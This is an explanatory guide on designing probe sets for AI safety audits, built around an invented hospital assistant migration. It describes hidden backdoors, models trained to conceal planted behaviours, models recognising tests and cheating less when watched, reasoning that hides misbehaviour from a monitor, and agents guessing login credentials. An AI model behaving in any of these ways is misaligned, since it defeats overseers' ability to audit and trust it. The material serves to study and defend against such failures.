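All of these assumptions concern models that come out of ordinary training, so they offer no protection against a developer who deliberately hides something. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern. Cryptographers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant a backdoor so well hidden that a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from a clean one. For some simple types of model, they also proved that a developer can hide a backdoor from an inspector who can read all the weights.

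These theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but they don't imply that the backdoors are common or that training could produce one by accident. Someone inspecting a large modern network may also have an advantage that the theorems for simple models don't rule out. But the theorems do show that no general method can certify every possible model by testing its inputs and outputs alone.

The 3/n bound holds for such a model as long as its users send ordinary inputs, because a secret pattern would almost never occur among them by chance. The bound fails once someone who knows the pattern starts using it, because that person chooses the inputs and the ratio w between use and testing therefore has no limit. An auditor who cannot rule out a hostile developer therefore needs evidence about who trained the model, on what data and with what safeguards, in addition to any probe set.

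## Putting together a probe set for a safety audit

A carefully chosen probe set can expose many of the differences that ordinary training produces, but no probe set can rule out a well-hidden backdoor. The auditor first decides which differences would be dangerous, then looks for inputs that would reveal them, and finally tests the probe set before relying on its results.

### An invented audit

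This section uses an invented example throughout. A hospital uses an AI assistant to answer staff questions and update patients' records, and the assistant's developer wants to move it to a new model. Staff have relied on the older model for two years, so it serves as the trusted reference. An auditor has to find out whether the new model shares the older one's concept of harm to a person.

The auditor trains a harm detector on each model's activations, using the same labelled texts for both and keeping those texts out of the probe set. The models agree on an input if both detectors classify it the same way, as "harm" or "no harm". Medical staff also label every probe input, so the auditor can tell which model is right when the two disagree.

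The auditor writes down the claim before collecting any inputs: "The two detectors agree on at least 95% of English-language requests from hospital staff, and on more than 70% of the requests in each situation listed in advance." This claim is weaker than the claim that both detectors track the same concept, but the list can include situations in which rival concepts of harm would lead to different answers.

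### Choosing the inputs

The auditor first lists situations in which a difference would matter. Nurses, pharmacists and old incident reports are good sources. The list might include an overdose caused by a typing error, a delay that hurts someone weeks later, and a painful treatment the patient has agreed to. For each situation, the auditor records which answer would be a mistake.

Gaps in other audits can suggest further entries for the probe set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists several in the company's automated audit, which ran about 4,100 sessions per model. Most sessions were in English, few involved very long tasks, and the company thought it needed more tasks that a model can complete only by breaking out of its test environment. In a similar probe for a hospital assistant, a nurse could ask it to complete a form that needs a signature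 it cannot obtain.

To cover ordinary use, the auditor draws 1,000 requests at random from the hospital's logs, after removing patients' details. These show how often the models disagree in normal work, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. If 2% of requests involve harm, two detectors that each answered "harm" at random 2% of the time would still agree on 96% of requests (0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96). The auditor therefore has to report harmful and harmless requests separately. A random 1,000 would contain only about 20 harmful ones, too few to learn much about any particular kind of harm. The logs also come from conversations with the older model, and staff may have stopped asking for things it refused.

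The crossed set separates harm from the features that usually accompany it. The auditor suspects three: alarming words, an intention to hurt someone, and a request for the assistant to act, as opposed to summarising a text. The first two combine with harm as follows:

| Person harmed | Alarming words | Intention to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A visitor stabs a patient |
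| Yes | Yes | No | A scalpel slips and the patient bleeds to death |
| Yes | No | Yes | A carer deliberately leaves out a diabetic's insulin |
| Yes | No | No | A typing error gives a patient 50 mg instead of 5 mg |
| No | Yes | Yes | A man tries to poison his brother but uses sugar by mistake |
| No | Yes | No | A new filter kills every germ in the water |
| No | No | Yes | A resentful nurse swaps a patient's tablets for what turns out to be the same drug |
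| No | No | No | A clerk corrects the spelling of a name |

Each row needs a version that asks the assistant to act and one that does not, which makes 16 combinations. With 50 inputs per combination, the set has 800 inputs. The 50 inputs should each describe a different situation rather than reword the same one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six paraphrases of most questions but counted each group of six as one independent item, because a model's answers to paraphrases tend to be correlated.

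The auditor then adds 100 altered requests and 100 rare ones. Each altered request is an ordinary request with one detail changed, such as a dose raised from 5 mg to 50 mg or the dangerous line moved to page 40 of a long record. The rare requests come from the original list of situations.

Finally, the auditor runs both models on another 100,000 logged requests, and staff label a random 200 of those on which the detectors disagree. If the detectors disagree on 1,500 requests and the new model is wrong on 150 of the 200, then the new model is wrong and the older one right on about 1.1% of the 100,000 requests. The auditor leaves these 200 inputs out of every average because they were chosen for disagreement, so agreement on them is always 0.

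| Group | Inputs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary requests | 1,000 | How often the models disagree in normal work |
| Crossed | 800 | Which features each detector responds to |
| Altered | 100 | Whether one change of detail affects both models alike |
| Rare | 100 | Whether the models agree where a mistake would be most serious |
| Selected for disagreement | 200 | Which model is right when they differ |

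### A pass rule and results by group

The auditor sets the pass rule before running either model on the probe set. For ordinary requests, the rule allows at most 30 disagreements in 1,000. A model with a true disagreement rate of 5% would almost never pass.

The rule for the crossed set is harder to choose because a good model has 16 chances to fail, one for each combination. Suppose the auditor requires 45 agreements out of 50 in every combination. A new model with a true agreement of 95% everywhere would pass any one combination 96% of the time, but all 16 only 54% of the time. If the auditor requires 43 instead, the model would pass all 16 about 95% of the time. A combination with a true agreement of 70% would pass less than 1% of the time, but one at 85% would pass about half the time, so the rule reliably catches only serious exceptions. Catching moderate ones would require more inputs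 in each combination.

Now suppose the results are good almost everywhere. On 1,900 of the 2,000 inputs that count towards an average, agreement is 0.98. On the other 100, it is 0.20. The overall average is

$$0.95\times0.98+0.05\times0.20\approx0.94$$

All 100 inputs come from two combinations, in which someone suffers harm by accident and the text describes it in plain words. The new model's detector misses most of these accidents, including the tenfold overdose. The average of 0.94 doesn't show this pattern, and a reader could take it to mean that the two models differ a little everywhere. The average also depends on how many inputs of each kind the auditor collected. Another 1,000 ordinary requests would raise it to 0.95 without any change in either model.

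If the auditor had crossed only harm and alarming words, they would have seen an agreement of 0.59 on plainly worded harm and might not have noticed that the detector had no trouble with deliberate harm. Even with the full design, the problem may be in the detector rather than the model. If retraining the detector on other accidents fixes the problem, the activations contain the information the original detector missed.

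A real audit can miss a change in the same way. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a deliberately altered model on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, although the score for self-interested behaviour fell by about 18 percentage points.

### Testing the probe set with a planted difference

If the audit finds no difference between the models, either they agree or the probe set missed a difference. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. A colleague who did not write the inputs trains a copy of the older model to differ in a known way, for example by ignoring harm from delayed treatment. The auditor compares the copy with the original without knowing what changed. The colleague also trains a second copy for just as long on harmless text, because any further training may shift the activations a little.

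The auditor also needs a null test, where the true difference is zero. For example, the auditor can train two detectors on the older model, each using a different half of the labelled texts. If these two detectors disagree on 3% of inputs, a 2% disagreement between the old and new models' detectors is no evidence that the models' concepts differ.

Kaplan used both kinds of control to measure changes in behaviour. The study trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. A known share of the answers was subtly harmful. It then asked each copy questions that tested whether it would decline resources or influence beyond what its task needed. The table shows the change in the percentage of acceptable answers, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice:

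| Share of harmful answers in training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test detected the planted change only when 90% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same questions revealed a large change in the same model at 50%. Kaplan recorded the activations with reasoning off, and they had also moved steadily as the harmful share grew. An auditor without a positive control would have passed the 75% copy and had no reason to turn reasoning off. The model's settings are therefore part of the test conditions, as the inputs are.

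Controls also show how small a difference the probe set can detect. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, because a test would detect a change of that size 80% of the time. For the questions on self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points with reasoning on, when nearly all answers were acceptable, and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many independent questions. A report of "no change" should state how large a change could have gone unnoticed.

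A positive control tests only the kind of difference that someone planted, so the colleague in the hospital example should prepare several. If the probe set finds nine of ten planted differences, the 95% interval for its true detection rate still runs from about 55% to 99.7%. That rate applies to differences like the planted ones, and a real difference may be subtler. The audit should also include interventions. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) found that some models pass static audits, which only observe them, but differ from safe models under intervention.

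### AuditBench

Auditors do not have to make all their own altered models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and deferring to users even when they are wrong. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then using one of two methods to train it not to confess.

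They measured how often an AI investigator could identify the behaviour. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
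| Chat plus generated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus pre-written openings for the model's answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus a method that pushes the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to write varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%). Varied inputs probably explain part of the gain, but the helper also meant the investigator didn't have to decide when to use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.

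The inputs also limited several of the tools that examine activations, since three of them read the model's response to only 50 generic prompts. For some behaviours that was enough. With one version of a model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using a tool that describes activations in words. But none of the tools that use activations helped with a model that gives purely positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Generic prompts are unlikely to come from such a researcher. When the helper model prompted this model to write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

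Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. An auditor who makes every positive control the same way may therefore greatly overestimate how well the probe set works.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise gradually during training, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces. Their main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. AuditBench tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour, but the hospital auditor wants to know whether two models share a concept. The auditor could still run the probe set on an AuditBench model and the original Llama, and check whether the two models differ on the right group of inputs.

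### Models that recognise a test

Auditors write many of their probe inputs, and these may be tidier than real requests or present an unusually clear dilemma. A model may then represent "this is a test" along with the content. That feature confounds the whole probe set, since most of the inputs have it and ordinary requests do not. In practice, then, a system could be grue-like, matching the reference only on the probe set.

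Recent models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a detector trained on activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

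These measurements also depend on the choice of probe inputs. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge the realism of real-use records that the same six models had produced. Every judge rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and differences between the source models explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgments. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. An auditor measuring how recognisable a probe set is should therefore compare it with real conversations produced by the model under study or a closely related one.

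A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes adding one line to a task on which models often cheat. The line told them that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single, rather obvious task, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how large it usually is.

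The effect can also go the other way. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1's activations suggested that it took the situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company reported that test awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know the size and direction of the effect to judge how far to adjust the audit's results.

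The hospital auditor can treat "looks like a test" as a fifth feature and cross it with the others, which doubles the number of combinations to 32. It takes less work to present 100 of the crossed inputs in two forms, once as a short, tidy question and once inside a real record with its usual abbreviations and irrelevant notes. If agreement differs between the two forms, the tidy version is a poor guide to how the model behaves on the wards. Kaplan did a simpler check, rating how test-like each question seemed. The most test-like questions showed at least as much change as the rest, which is reassuring for that study but does not rule out an effect.

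### Training that fits the audit's inputs

Developers who know the probe inputs can deliberately or accidentally train the new model on them, which raises its score without changing its concept of harm. The auditor therefore writes 75 inputs for each combination, shows 25 to the developers and keeps 50 hidden for the final assessment. If the models agree much more on the 400 inputs the developers saw than on the 800 they did not see, the training probably fitted the new model to the examples it was shown.

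A sealed set does not help if all its inputs share the format of the training data. Kaplan describes an earlier case in which researchers gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked safe in chat tests but stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. The hospital auditor therefore has good reason to include requests to update a record as well as questions about one.

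Training against the detector is even riskier. In another case Kaplan describes, researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. If developers used the auditor's harm detector as a training signal, the detector's later readings would be much weaker evidence.

Repeated audits create the same problem more slowly. Once the auditor reports that the new model misses plainly worded accidents, the developers will reasonably train it on accidents. The next audit needs unused examples of accidents, along with related cases such as delayed treatment, to check whether the model's concept has improved or only its answers to familiar examples.

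Auditors can also fit the probe set to their own early results. Kaplan chose to study self-interest because it had shown one of the clearest changes in the preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the main test. The measured fall shrank from about 18 points in the preliminary run to 12 in the main test. The preliminary estimate was so uncertain that chance could explain the difference, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a measure for its large effect.

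Developers can help readers judge these risks by describing their inputs. Anthropic states that, except where marked, its alignment tests do not reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. It also says that it examined Mythos 5.1's activations using transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, as did all the activations. The analysis may therefore explain some known incidents, but it cannot estimate how common such internal states are. It could also miss a problem that never led to suspicious behaviour or that appeared only later in training.

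### Faults in the trusted reference

Agreement with the older model is reassuring only where the older model is right. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every production model it tested tried to guess the credentials in every run. An audit that compared a newer one of these models with an older one would have found that they behaved the same way, even though both were at fault.

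The staff's labels show how common such faults are. Suppose the older and new models are each wrong on 10 of the 100 rare inputs:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 88 | 2 |
| Older model wrong | 2 | 8 |

The models agree on 96 inputs, but both are wrong on 8 of these. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect only one shared error and 82 agreements. Part of the high score therefore comes from errors the models share. The table also shows two inputs where the new model is right and the older model is wrong, and these disagreements should not count against the new model.

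An older model may also be too weak to detect a problem. Anthropic used less capable models to check its computer-use training environments for ways to cheat, but they missed some that a later model found. A new audit then flagged about half of the environments because they rewarded cheating or made it possible. In the hospital, the older model might never have learned that two new drugs are dangerous together. Its detector would be a poor standard for such cases, so the auditor should rely on a pharmacist's labels instead.

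Kaplan partly defends imperfect judges. If the same judge rates a model before and after a change, the judge's constant errors cancel out, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This works for comparing an altered copy with the original, as in a positive control, but it does not show that either version is right.

A second reference from a different developer can expose some shared errors, though models trained on similar data may share those too. Human labels can also be wrong, so at least two people should label the rare cases independently. Where they often disagree, the noise ceiling is low. If the auditor uses a model to label the inputs, it should also come from another family. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that a Claude model had produced it.

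### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for the hospital audit with invented answers.

| What to report | Hospital audit |
|---|---|
| The claim, and which disagreements count as mistakes | At least 95% agreement on English-language staff requests, with no listed situation at 70% or less; staff labels decide who is wrong |
| The trusted reference and its known faults | The older model, which is wrong on 10 of the 100 rare inputs |
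| The source of each group of inputs and how the auditor selected it | Random logs, a crossed set, altered requests, rare cases and selected disagreements |
| The features crossed, and suspected confounds left uncrossed | Harm, alarming words, intention and a request to act; the patient's age remains uncrossed |
| The version of each model, the layer and the settings | Final versions, a layer chosen in advance, with reasoning on and off |
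| What the developers had seen | 400 of the 1,200 crossed inputs |
| The pass rule and when the auditor fixed it | At most 30 disagreements in 1,000 ordinary requests and at least 43 agreements out of 50 in each combination; fixed before the first run |
| The result for each group, with its size and uncertainty | Two combinations failed, with 10 agreements out of 50 in each (95% interval 10% to 34%) |
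| The null test | Two detectors trained on the older model disagreed on 1% of inputs |
| The positive controls, including any that the probe set missed | Found nine of ten planted differences; missed one about delayed treatment |
| How easily the new model recognises the inputs as a test, and what effect this has | AUC of 0.80 against real requests; agreement 3 points lower on realistic versions |
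| Errors that both models share | 8 of the 100 rare inputs |
| Situations the probe set does not cover | Other languages, tasks lasting several days and work alongside other AI systems |
| The verdict | Fail: the new model's detector misses accidental harm described in plain words |
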